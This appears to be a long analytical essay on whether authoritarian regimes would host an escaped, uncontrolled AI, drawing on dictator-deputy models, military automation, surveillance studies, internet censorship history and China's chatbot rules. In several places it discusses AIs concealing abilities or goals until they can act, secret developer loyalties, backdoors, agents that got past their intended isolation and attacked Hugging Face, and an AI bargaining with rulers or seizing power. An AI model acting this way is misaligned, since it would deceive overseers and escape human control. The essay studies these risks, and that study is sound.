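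Barring a servant from the throne protected a ruler only against being replaced by that servant. The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model does not want to rule but betrays his master to someone else for a reward, which a eunuch could do as easily as a prince. *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, describes a model in progress, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the servant may seize power for himself. Choosing someone whom nobody would accept as emperor helps against that danger, but only because people would refuse to obey him. Machines would obey whether or not their commander had a legitimate claim. If Shulman's AI controlled its own server farms and robots, it might not need anyone in the capital to recognise it. It could also help a rival take power in exchange for the computers and protection it wanted.

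Gehlbach and his co-authors also let the ruler decide whether to have a right-hand man at all, which makes their model closer to the choice about hosting an autonomous AI. They find three patterns. Some rulers, like Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda in the 1970s, have no regular right-hand man. A ruler does without one if he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a struggle for power, or if power brings such large rewards that any deputy would want to seize it. Rulers usually choose a deputy who is neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Kemal Atatürk, who was supremely able himself, could rely on an equally able İsmet İnönü, but Gehlbach calls such partnerships the exception.

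If an AI outclassed every human at politics and war, all rulers would be in Amin's position, and by this reasoning they should refuse it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far below that level, and a ruler might think he could manage them. The model therefore predicts that rulers become more reluctant as the gap in ability grows, provided they judge the gap correctly. Gehlbach presents the historical figures as illustrations of the patterns, not as a test.

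### The governor's dilemma

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call a broader version of this problem the governor's dilemma. Anyone who governs through others needs competent helpers, and competent helpers are hard to control. Tightening control takes away some of the freedom that made the helpers useful, so the policy may fail, but a governor who gives them room to do the job well may lose control of them.

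In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier is dangerous because he knows things that the dictator does not. Abbott and colleagues put more weight on how much the governor needs his helper. A militia that holds the border has leverage over the government, even if the government knows exactly what the militia is doing, because the border would be open without it. Some of the fear of an uncontrolled AI comes from its opacity, but a ministry that could read an AI's every calculation would still hesitate to switch it off if the air defences depended on it.

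Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the dilemma to the AI that officials use for tasks such as processing tax returns and welfare claims. As an agency hands tasks to the system, it loses the staff who knew how to do them, and taking the tasks back becomes expensive. They call this "failure by success" because good early results encourage the dependence that later causes trouble. In their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, descriptions of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. The respondents were citizens of a democracy reading about public offices, and a dictator may react differently, but a ruler might also welcome the benefits of AI while feeling a loss of control.

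The dilemma also suggests that a government will not settle permanently on how much freedom to give a helper. It may grant more in a crisis and withdraw it afterwards, as rulers have often done with generals and militias, but it might not be able to withdraw it from an AI it cannot control.

### What the servant could do elsewhere

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models how a subordinate's loyalty depends on his prospects after the dictator falls. The subordinate does a job, such as running the economy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chances of survival. If the dictator falls, a later one may hire the subordinate. Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates are more loyal, because they are less likely to be hired again and so have more to lose if the dictator falls.

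An escaped AI has little stake in its host's survival if it has copies in several countries, or if other governments would gladly take it in. But if its only copy runs on the host's machines and every other state would delete it, it depends on its host as much as a useless minister does, however capable it is, and has good reason to keep him in power. So a ruler ought to care a great deal about how many copies exist, though he would find it hard to check the AI's claim that there was only one.

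Zakharov also finds that dictators who value economic performance hire more competent subordinates and spend less time in office, while those who give more weight to the future hire incompetent subordinates more often. A ruler who expects to govern for another twenty years would therefore be more cautious about an AI than one who is thinking only about the next few months. The apparent conflict with Egorov and Sonin's finding that an insecure dictator prefers loyalty may come from two meanings of insecurity. A ruler who would die if he lost power, but who may still rule for decades, has much to protect. One who expects to lose power this year unless something changes has little future to consider, so he chooses based on immediate survival.

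### Where an AI is unlike a vizier

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler chooses how competent his servant will be. In Gehlbach's, chance determines a candidate's competence, but the ruler can reject anyone too able. He might be unable to measure an AI's abilities. It could hide some of them, so a ruler who wanted a servant no more able than Molotov might take in something far more capable. Its abilities could also grow once it had more chips. Egorov and Sonin assume that each lieutenant serves for only one period, which is reasonable for officials who retire or die, but an AI could outlast several rulers and wait for a weak one.

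The ruler's weakness is also a matter of chance in their model. The lieutenant can see whether the ruler is vulnerable but cannot make him vulnerable. A lieutenant who sees no danger stays loyal because there is nobody strong enough to betray the ruler to. An AI with access to the state's networks could create the danger itself, by leaking secrets, setting one security agency against another or disabling the palace guard's communications. Its good behaviour in quiet times would then be worth much less to the ruler than a human adviser's.

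A vizier also needs a motive. He betrays the dictator because somebody pays him more, so the dictator can look for the paymaster by watching bank accounts, meetings and relatives abroad. An AI can do harm without a paymaster. Wuttke and colleagues note that an AI system's output can diverge from what a government wants because of biased training data, mistakes in the model or badly defined goals, with no self-interest involved. Nobody had bribed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a security service looking for a paymaster would not have found one.

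## Does distrust of people make rulers prefer machines?

A ruler who can trust neither his generals nor his police may try to rely on fewer of them. Machines could watch the population, guard the palace and break up demonstrations, and unlike soldiers or police, they would have no relatives among the demonstrators. So the obsession with control that makes a regime fear an uncontrolled AI may also attract it to AI. This supports the advantage view only if the ruler is also attracted to machines he cannot command.

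### Soldiers who can refuse

In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners who had put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest soon gave up. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions. If a government treats those people too badly, they may stage a coup or stand aside while somebody else overthrows it. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both checks.

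Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, extends the point beyond the army. Even a dictatorship needs civil servants and workers, which spreads power around. AI systems loyal to a single person could take over all of their work. The report discusses possible future systems that no dictator can buy today, including AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. But even a partly automated army could shift power toward the ruler. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, and a small automated guard might likewise give a ruler who feared a coup a good deal of protection.

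Heather Roff described the financial side of this in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Dictators stay in power by giving money, status and offices to the people they depend on. A ruler doesn't have to give autonomous weapons a raise or worry that they will change their minds about a policy, so with enough of them he could intimidate his supporters instead of paying them. In a comment under the article, a reader described a version that needs much less advanced technology. Riot-control robots might still need human operators, but the operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, with everything they did recorded, and a small number of armed loyalists could watch them all. People would still make the decisions, but far fewer people would be involved, and they would find it harder to refuse orders.

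The ruler would still depend on whoever built the machines. Forethought warns that a developer could train a system with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The developer could also have that system build the same loyalty into its successors. A dictator with a robot guard might therefore depend on a few dozen engineers instead of thousands of soldiers. He could watch so few people closely, but one traitor among them might turn the whole guard at once, whereas a plotter has to win over human soldiers unit by unit.

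A hacker could do the same if the machines shared a flaw, and an uncontrolled AI would probably be best at breaking into software. A regime that had automated its guard would have more to fear from such an AI on its networks than one that still relied on human guards.

### Autocracies and autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has argued for years that autocracies have a special reason to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he wrote that democracies can use military AI to risk fewer of their soldiers' lives, while autocracies would find it "inherently attractive" to hand some military decisions to algorithms because they do not trust their people. He repeated the argument in a Texas National Security Review interview, *Challenges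 and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), and applied it to the use of force against a regime's own population and to the launch of nuclear weapons.

In the same interview, Horowitz gave a reason to expect the opposite, which is that leaders of every kind like control and want to keep a way out in a crisis. He compared letting an AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons to throwing out the steering wheel. He thought the desire for control had prevailed so far, because the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they don't want AI to make such decisions.

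The two arguments are compatible. An autocrat who distrusts his subordinates can want fewer people between himself and the weapon and still insist on giving the order himself.

Horowitz reasons from incentives and does not compare how quickly different regimes have automated. His examples from 2018 suggest that other motives matter too. South Korea, a democracy, had developed a semi-autonomous weapon to guard its border with the North, and Israel was funding AI to predict rocket launches. He attributed the interest of rich countries with small populations in such systems to their shortage of recruits.

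China offers a better test, because its leader has been removing generals while his army buys AI. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. Only Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector remain on the commission, which normally has seven members. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of the army's procurement requests, think the removals and the AI purchases may be connected. They believe the leadership does not fully trust its chain of command, and may look to AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

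In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports their argument and compares it with what the army publishes about itself. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The number insisting that a human commander must keep the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than coverage of AI as a whole. The reason they usually give is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim concludes that if Xi is replacing commanders with AI, he is doing so against the army's stated position.

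These counts show what the newspaper's editors are allowed to print, and officers may privately think otherwise. Officers also benefit from the claim that they are irreplaceable. The evidence is therefore consistent with Xi being drawn to machines because he distrusts his officers, and with the army resisting machines partly to protect its own standing. If so, an uncontrolled AI that could help Xi manage his generals might appeal to him but alarm the generals.

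The army's writers worry about losing control of their weapons. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that the same newspaper published in 2023. Some writers warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions or kill civilians indiscriminately, and urged keeping a human involved. Others looked forward to a stage when AI would dominate battlefield decisions from planning to combat. Takagi concludes that the army understands the dangers but is pressing on because it expects AI to create new forms of warfare.

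The disagreement shrinks when we consider which decisions are at stake. According to The Washington Times (2025), the analyst Larry Wortzel finds Chinese policy contradictory because Xi has agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, while army writings push aggressively for autonomy at the operational and tactical levels. But a centralised regime might well want both. A drone that picks its own targets in an area a commander has chosen takes discretion from a pilot or junior officer, not from the leader. It is also more like a naval mine than an uncontrolled AI, since the army owns it, decides where it goes and can stop sending it.

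### Orders that outlive the leader

Nuclear command gives rulers their strongest reason to rely on machines, because an enemy might kill them before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that case, and it entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes the system in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing heavily on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on, and it would check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for working links to the high command. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

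The designers had also considered a fully automatic version, without the officers. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, told an American interviewer in the 1990s that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had turned it down. The public evidence on the reasons is mostly recollections like this one, and former officials disagreed about how automatic the finished system was. Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate if the warning proved true.

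A North Korean law of September 2022 went further on paper. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces and requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not describe a machine that would launch the strike, and officers with standing orders could carry it out. The wording may be meant mainly to deter attempts to kill Kim.

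Horowitz told Texas National Security Review that he had no idea what North Korea thinks about AI and nuclear weapons, but that North Korea worried him more than the United States does. A country that fears losing its leader and its arsenal in one fast attack has reason to launch on a warning alone, or to authorise others in advance to launch, while a country that is sure some of its weapons would survive can wait. Horowitz also counts Perimeter and Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine that Russia is developing, as signs that Moscow is somewhat more willing than others to delegate.

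In both cases, though, the ruler delegates for a situation where he would already have lost control, and he decides in advance what will happen. Perimeter's sensors had no aims of their own, and the system stayed off until the leadership turned it on. A ruler who hosted an uncontrolled AI would give up control while he was alive and in office, without knowing what the AI would do with it. Neither example shows a dictator willing to do that. If Surikov's account is right, the Soviet example suggests some reluctance, because the high command would not leave even retaliation entirely to a machine.

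The Jamestown Foundation notes that China could use AI to process early-warning data or choose targets and still keep a promise of human control over the launch decision. The person deciding might have a few minutes to judge a warning he could not check, much as the Ming emperors could not check the drafts they signed.

### What AI has done for the police

The best evidence that AI already helps a regime against its own people comes from surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases worked, they used the weather, which makes protest more or less likely, to estimate roughly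 how much unrest to expect independently of police spending. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years.

The weather comparison measures the effect only indirectly, and the study covers one technology in one country. It does show officials responding to disorder by buying software, but police officers operated that software, and the state could punish the Chinese companies that sold it.

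Repression also damages the data that such software learns from. Frightened people stop writing what they think, and censors delete much of what remains, so the training data contains few examples of what the AI has to find. Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* In an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more past censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really want, and more data did not easily solve the problem.

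Lim expects something similar in the army. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear will report that his unit is ready even if it isn't, and the false report then goes into the systems meant to correct for bad officers. Software that works from cameras or sonar would be much less affected.

Yang also found that the existence of the free world can make AI better at censorship. A secret police force might therefore get more use from a system trained on text from countries where people can write freely than from one trained on domestic text. An AI that had escaped from an American company would then have something to offer even a government with capable engineers of its own.

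*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a "calibration dilemma" that no AI could remove. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, who then have a grievance, while raising it misses more real plots. When opponents are rare, even a very accurate system raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 people in a million are real threats, and the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of the threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 10 real threats and 10,000 innocent people, so about one alarm in a thousand will be correct.

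A smaller share of the alarms would be false if a ruler used the same system to watch his own elite. If 100 officers out of 1,000 are disloyal, it will flag 99 of them and 9 loyal officers, so more than nine in ten alarms will be correct. An AI that was nearly useless for finding dissidents in a large population might therefore be good at finding plotters in an officer corps, if it could stay as accurate against people who know how to hide. A dictator who fears his subordinates more than his citizens may find this the most tempting service an AI could offer.

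Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Beijing handles the dilemma by tightening controls and then abruptly loosening them. During the pandemic, a health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or leave home. In Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. After demonstrations in several cities that November, Beijing dropped most of its pandemic controls within weeks. Both misusing the codes and lifting the controls required officials who could change the settings. A regime that had handed surveillance to an AI it could not control might be unable to loosen restrictions when the public turned against them.

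Machines have also been a poor substitute for people when a regime's survival was at stake. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it. When millions protested in January 2026, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Rulers still need people who will shoot, which gives them a reason to want machines that could replace those people but also suggests that such machines are far off.

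### Machines that obey

Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", build no power bases of their own and don't challenge authority out of conviction. An uncontrolled AI doesn't meet that condition. It might gather supporters, bargain or change sides, just as the ruler feared his generals would when he decided to get rid of them. His distrust of people gives him a reason to acquire obedient machines, and an uncontrolled AI can benefit from that distrust only if he mistakes it for an obedient one.

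Forethought thinks that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, meaning that its aims plainly differ from theirs. But they might use a system that hid its aims, and after a successful coup the AI might take power for itself. Researchers have already built simple AI systems that conceal a goal until they can act on it. A ruler may also misjudge how far to trust an AI. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid relying on it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. A dictator whose advisers had shown him a few impressive demonstrations could easily trust it too much.

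An AI that came from abroad and tried to negotiate with the ruler would have a harder time convincing him that it was obedient, because it would already have disobeyed its developer. A model that his own engineers had trained or stolen would have no such record. If that model had secretly stopped obeying them, he might give it the work of people he distrusted, believing that this increased his control.

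The ruler would not have to decide whether to host the AI until he discovered the truth. By then he might have dismissed many of the officers who could have helped him shut it down, and he would trust the rest even less.

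## Did fear of losing control keep such regimes off the internet?

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC in December 2024 that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. She was replying to Tegmark's claim that the Party has no incentive to build AGI. She said people had made similar predictions about the internet, and "they all proved to be false". She expected Beijing to try to dominate AGI while building rules and technical controls that limit what AGI may do inside China.

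The internet is a useful test because it threatened the control of information, which these regimes guard closely according to the reluctance view, and because researchers have data on how quickly different governments adopted it. But Schaefer was talking about AI that China develops for itself. Whether her comparison extends to hosting an uncontrolled AI depends on how authoritarian regimes connected to the internet without losing power.

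### The dictator's dilemma

In 1985 George Shultz, then the American secretary of state, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that totalitarian states would fall further behind economically if they stifled the new information technologies, but that their control would erode if they allowed them. This became known as the dictator's dilemma. Christopher Kedzie of RAND, an American research institute, put the phrase in the subtitle of his 1997 study *Communication and Democracy*. Using data on email from 1993, he found that better-connected countries tended to have more political and civil liberties. The political scientist Helen Milner points out in *The Digital Divide* (2006) that he did not claim to know which caused which.

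In a 1995 presentation, now in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Kedzie described how the network might weaken a dictatorship. He suggested that people who learned that others lived better under democratic governments would want democracy too, and that they could tell the world about abuses their own government used to hide. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas (2003) wrote that it was conventional wisdom among policymakers, business leaders and journalists that the internet threatened authoritarian rule. They studied eight authoritarian governments and concluded that the state could steer the internet toward its own goals.

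(The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the same name to a different problem, which Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) examine in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* Repression can make a ruler less secure because it deprives him of information about discontent. That dilemma is about what a ruler can find out, while the one Shultz described is about whether he should let a technology in.)

Shultz's argument depends on a government having to accept the technology whole. An exporter needs email and prices from abroad, but not opposition newspapers. If a government can provide what exporters need and block most opposition news without giving up too much, it doesn't have to choose between growth and control.

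### Two studies of who connected

Milner examined 184 countries between 1991 and 2001. In 2000, an average of 12 per cent of the population used the internet in democracies, compared with 2 per cent in autocracies. Wealth explains part of this gap, but democracies had higher internet use at every level of income. In middle-income countries, the figures were 6 per cent for democracies and 2 per cent for autocracies.

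She then tracked each country over time, using a statistical model to control for its income, population, urbanisation and the spread of the internet elsewhere. She measured democracy on a scale from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Each additional point was associated with about 3 per cent more internet users. Compounded over the whole scale, this gives a full democracy a little under twice as many users as a complete autocracy, so democracy by itself accounts for much less than the sixfold gap in the averages.

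Milner's explanation is that autocrats have more to fear from the internet and more ways to restrict it. Jordan's government kept access expensive through taxes and its telephone monopoly, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000. Cuba let only a few public institutions use the web. But many of the policies she lists, such as filtering and surveillance, reduce the number of users indirectly, by frightening people or making the network less useful. They also discourage companies from investing. A government that wanted the internet for its economy could therefore still slow its spread, so slow adoption doesn't always show that a regime tried to keep the internet out.

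In *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann compared only autocracies, following up to 81 of them from 1993 to 2010. They asked whether the regimes that censored the press most were slower to expand the internet, as they should have been if fear of free information drove the decision.

Rød and Weidmann found that tighter press censorship predicted more internet use, not less. In a model that compares each country with itself over time and accounts for the share of people already online, a ten-point increase on a 100-point scale of press censorship predicted that the share online would be about 0.3 percentage points higher a year later. That effect is small, but the average share in their data was only about 5 per cent, and an extra 0.3 points each year would add up to roughly three points over a decade. The relationship also held when they measured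 censorship three years earlier. Internet use did not predict later censorship, which suggests that control of the press came before internet expansion.

The press censorship score indirectly measures how much a regime worries about public opinion. A government that is becoming better organised might get better at both censoring newspapers and laying cables, without either causing the other. Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in competence, but not of improvements during the period.

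### Why the findings seem to differ

Milner found that autocracies were slower than democracies to adopt the internet, and Rød and Weidmann found that autocracies that censored heavily were faster than other autocracies. Both can be true, because the studies compare different groups. A dictatorship with strict censorship can be well behind Sweden and still be ahead of one with a freer press. Among autocracies, a country's score on the democracy scale Milner used made no significant difference to how fast the internet grew.

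The two studies also cover different periods. Milner's data end in 2001, when few people in autocracies were online and filtering was still new. Rød and Weidmann's data run until 2010, when average internet use in autocracies had risen to about 20 per cent. Taken together, the studies most likely mean that fear slowed these regimes at first, and that those best able to control information then had the least reason to hold back.

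According to Kalathil and Boas, the Saudi government delayed public access to the internet until it had the technology and institutions to censor it. When it opened the network to the public in the late 1990s, all foreign traffic came through a single gateway, and anyone who tried to reach a forbidden site saw a notice that access was not allowed. By the early 2010s, about 15 million Saudis were online.

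Rød and Weidmann found no effect of internet use on later moves toward democracy. Between 2006 and 2010, nine autocracies with below-median internet use moved toward democracy, compared with five above the median. Still, the fear had some basis. *From the Web to the Streets* (2017) found that internet use made protests more likely in authoritarian states, though not in democracies. Rød and Weidmann's data also stop just before the Arab uprisings of 2011, when Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days but still fell.

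Schaefer overstates her case a little. As predicted, autocracies were slower to connect, and connection helped protesters. The larger claims, that regimes intent on control would have to stay offline or lose power, did fail.

### How China built its controls

China made its first full connection to the internet in April 1994. Michael Chase and James Mulvenon, two analysts whom Milner quotes, wrote in 2002 that prosperity had become essential to the regime's survival and that Beijing considered the internet a key engine of growth. They added that the internet also made it harder to suppress opposition. China's leaders saw both the benefit and the risk, so they expanded the network and added restrictions as it grew.

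China started with the physical connections. Rules issued in 1996 required all international traffic to pass through state-run gateways, so the government could filter it at a small number of points. Traffic soon became too heavy to inspect with central computers, as smaller states did, so the government made internet providers install routers that could block particular addresses. In 2002 the researchers Jonathan Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman tested about 200,000 websites and found that China was blocking nearly 19,000 of them.

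Licensing gave the state power over the companies. Under rules from September 2000, commercial websites needed a licence and non-commercial ones had to register. Under the same rules, companies were responsible for what their customers published and had to keep records, remove banned material and report it to the authorities. In 2002, according to Milner, providers also had to sign a "pledge on self-discipline" or risk being blacklisted or cut off. After that, companies that wanted to stay in business had good reason to censor more than the law required, and the state didn't have to read everything itself.

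Beijing came closer to refusing the global internet when it developed the "169 network", a separate Chinese-language system that officials could wall off from the rest of the world. That system never replaced the global internet, and by 2008 China had more internet users than any other country. The government could still switch the internet off where it felt threatened. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, it cut most of the region off for about ten months. North Korea, by contrast, has kept most of its people on a closed domestic network.

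China controlled the internet largely by threatening the people who ran and used it. A router can block a list of addresses, but the list is useful only because providers install it, editors delete what it misses, and users are afraid to look for ways around it. All of them have a business, a job or their freedom to lose.

### The network the Soviet Union did not build

Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network before the American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969, but the leadership never built it. The network was meant to help run the planned economy by carrying production figures to officials, not to let citizens talk to one another, so the failure to build it is not a clear example of a regime refusing the internet.

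Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel, proposed the first version of a nationwide Soviet computer network in 1959. In *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the historian Slava Gerovitch explains that Kitov wanted military computer centres to work on economic problems in peacetime. The army didn't want to mix military and civilian work on its machines. It rejected the plan, and Kitov lost his commission and his Party membership, according to *The Soviet Internet that never was* in TheArticle. Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, then designed a larger system called OGAS. New East Digital Archive describes a plan for some 20,000 mainframes at factories and other production sites, connected to Moscow through hundreds of regional centres.

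The Soviet leadership refused to fund OGAS in full in 1970. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. Benjamin Peters, who wrote *How Not to Network a Nation*, a history of the project, blames unregulated competition between institutions, which he contrasts with the subsidies and cooperation that produced ARPANET. He spoke of "mutinous ministries" in an interview with CaMP Anthropology.

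The Soviet ministries did want computers. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes the ministries as separate fiefdoms that would not share information or decisions. Each built its own system, incompatible with the rest. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

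Rivalry between ministries was therefore the main cause, and fear of losing control mattered mostly inside the bureaucracy. According to a declassified CIA text on Soviet management computing, senior managers might worry about losing control if computing spread to many sites, while their subordinates might worry that computing would centralise power. For the top leadership, a network that showed every factory's output was an attractive means of control. The case is weak evidence that a regime will reject a technology out of fear for its own survival. The locks on photocopiers in Soviet offices are better evidence of that fear, although the state restricted the machines rather than banning them.

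A regime's propaganda can be a poor guide to its intentions. From 1950 the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a capitalist pseudo-science. Gerovitch writes that the state was secretly building computers for its weapons programmes in the same years. Soviet engineers avoided the forbidden vocabulary, writing "storage" instead of "memory". A government could likewise denounce uncontrolled AIs in public while secretly negotiating with one.

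The ministries' behaviour could also hinder hosting if the AI needed a large national data centre. Several agencies would have to provide money and electricity, and any of them might obstruct the project to stop a rival from gaining power. A single agency that sheltered the AI in secret would not face this obstacle.

### What carries over to AI

Authoritarian governments did not consider the threat to their control reason enough to go without the internet. They wanted the growth and prestige it promised, and many looked for a way to adopt the internet with restrictions. There is good reason to expect the same of AI that they buy, build or steal, as Schaefer predicted.

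An uncontrolled AI is harder to restrict than the internet because, unlike the internet, it may have aims of its own. Dissidents looked for holes in the Chinese filters, but the network did not search for holes or persuade an engineer to leave one open. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, found a way around the isolation that OpenAI had intended for them. Beijing also could not rely on its usual pressure on companies. A provider obeys because it can lose its licence, but an escaped AI has no licence, and the state itself would be supplying its computers.

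China also had time to learn. It had been online for more than six years when it issued the rules of September 2000, and fewer than 2 per cent of its people were using the internet by the end of that year. Mistakes did little damage, and the government could correct them. A regime hosting an AI could start slowly too, but it would learn less, because an AI, unlike the internet, would have a reason to behave well while it was small.

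The Saudi government built restraints on the internet before it connected the public. A government following the same policy would refuse to host an AI that nobody can reliably command, or would wait until somebody invented restraints that worked. The precedent is therefore much stronger evidence that such regimes would adopt AI with restraints than that they would accept an agent that cannot be restrained.

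But the decision would depend on whether officials believed their restraints would hold, and their success with the internet could mislead them. Foreigners told Chinese leaders for years that they could not control the internet, and those leaders then controlled it more thoroughly than almost anyone had expected. They may well discount a similar warning about an AI, even if it is correct.

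## What do China's rules for chatbots and AI agents show?

China has promoted AI while adding restrictions as more people use it, much as it did with the internet. Its chatbot rules, which date from 2023, mostly govern what an AI may say. Its documents on AI agents are newer and looser, but more relevant to whether China would host an AI it could not control.

### A company has to answer for the chatbot

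China's rules for public chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven central government agencies signed them, including the Ministry of Public Security. A chatbot must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The measures also cover discrimination, privacy and copyright, which other countries regulate too, but Zou and Zhang, two academics who analysed the measures, identify the security of information content as their main focus.

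The measures hold the provider liable as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes. If the chatbot produces something illegal, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, with prosecution if there was a crime.

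There would be no company to hold liable for an escaped AI. A ministry that hosted the AI could take on a company's duties, but the most important duty is to retrain a model that misbehaves, and nobody can reliably retrain an uncontrolled AI.

The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A system that a security agency kept in a closed data centre would presumably be exempt too.

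### How a chatbot passes its test

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), specifies what a provider has to do. It took effect on November 1, 2025. A catalogue of Chinese standards lists it as recommended, not mandatory, but it is meant to support the filing and testing of public chatbots, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approval. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

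Before a developer collects training data from a website or another source, it examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect from that source. It takes a second sample after collection and applies the same limit. The developer then filters the remaining data using keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks. A developer that needs foreign data must combine it with Chinese data.

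Next, people label examples that teach the model which answers are safe. These labelers must first pass an assessment, a different person must review their work, and a reviewer must approve every safety example. The developer also builds a bank of questions designed to provoke bad answers, uses it to improve the model, and tests again after each update. It must regularly search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave in ways its owner did not intend. This is one of the few provisions that cover more than content.

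A model passes only if at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers are free of all 31 risks on the standard's list. It must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal material, but it must answer all the others, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

In practice, the regulator has asked companies for 20,000 to 70,000 test questions per model, according to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Tech Jack Solutions, a company that summarises AI rules for businesses, gives the 2025 standard's minimum as 2,000 test questions, so the written rule may be milder than what officials demanded the year before.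 Woo describes the result as an ideological test that a chatbot has to pass before it goes public.

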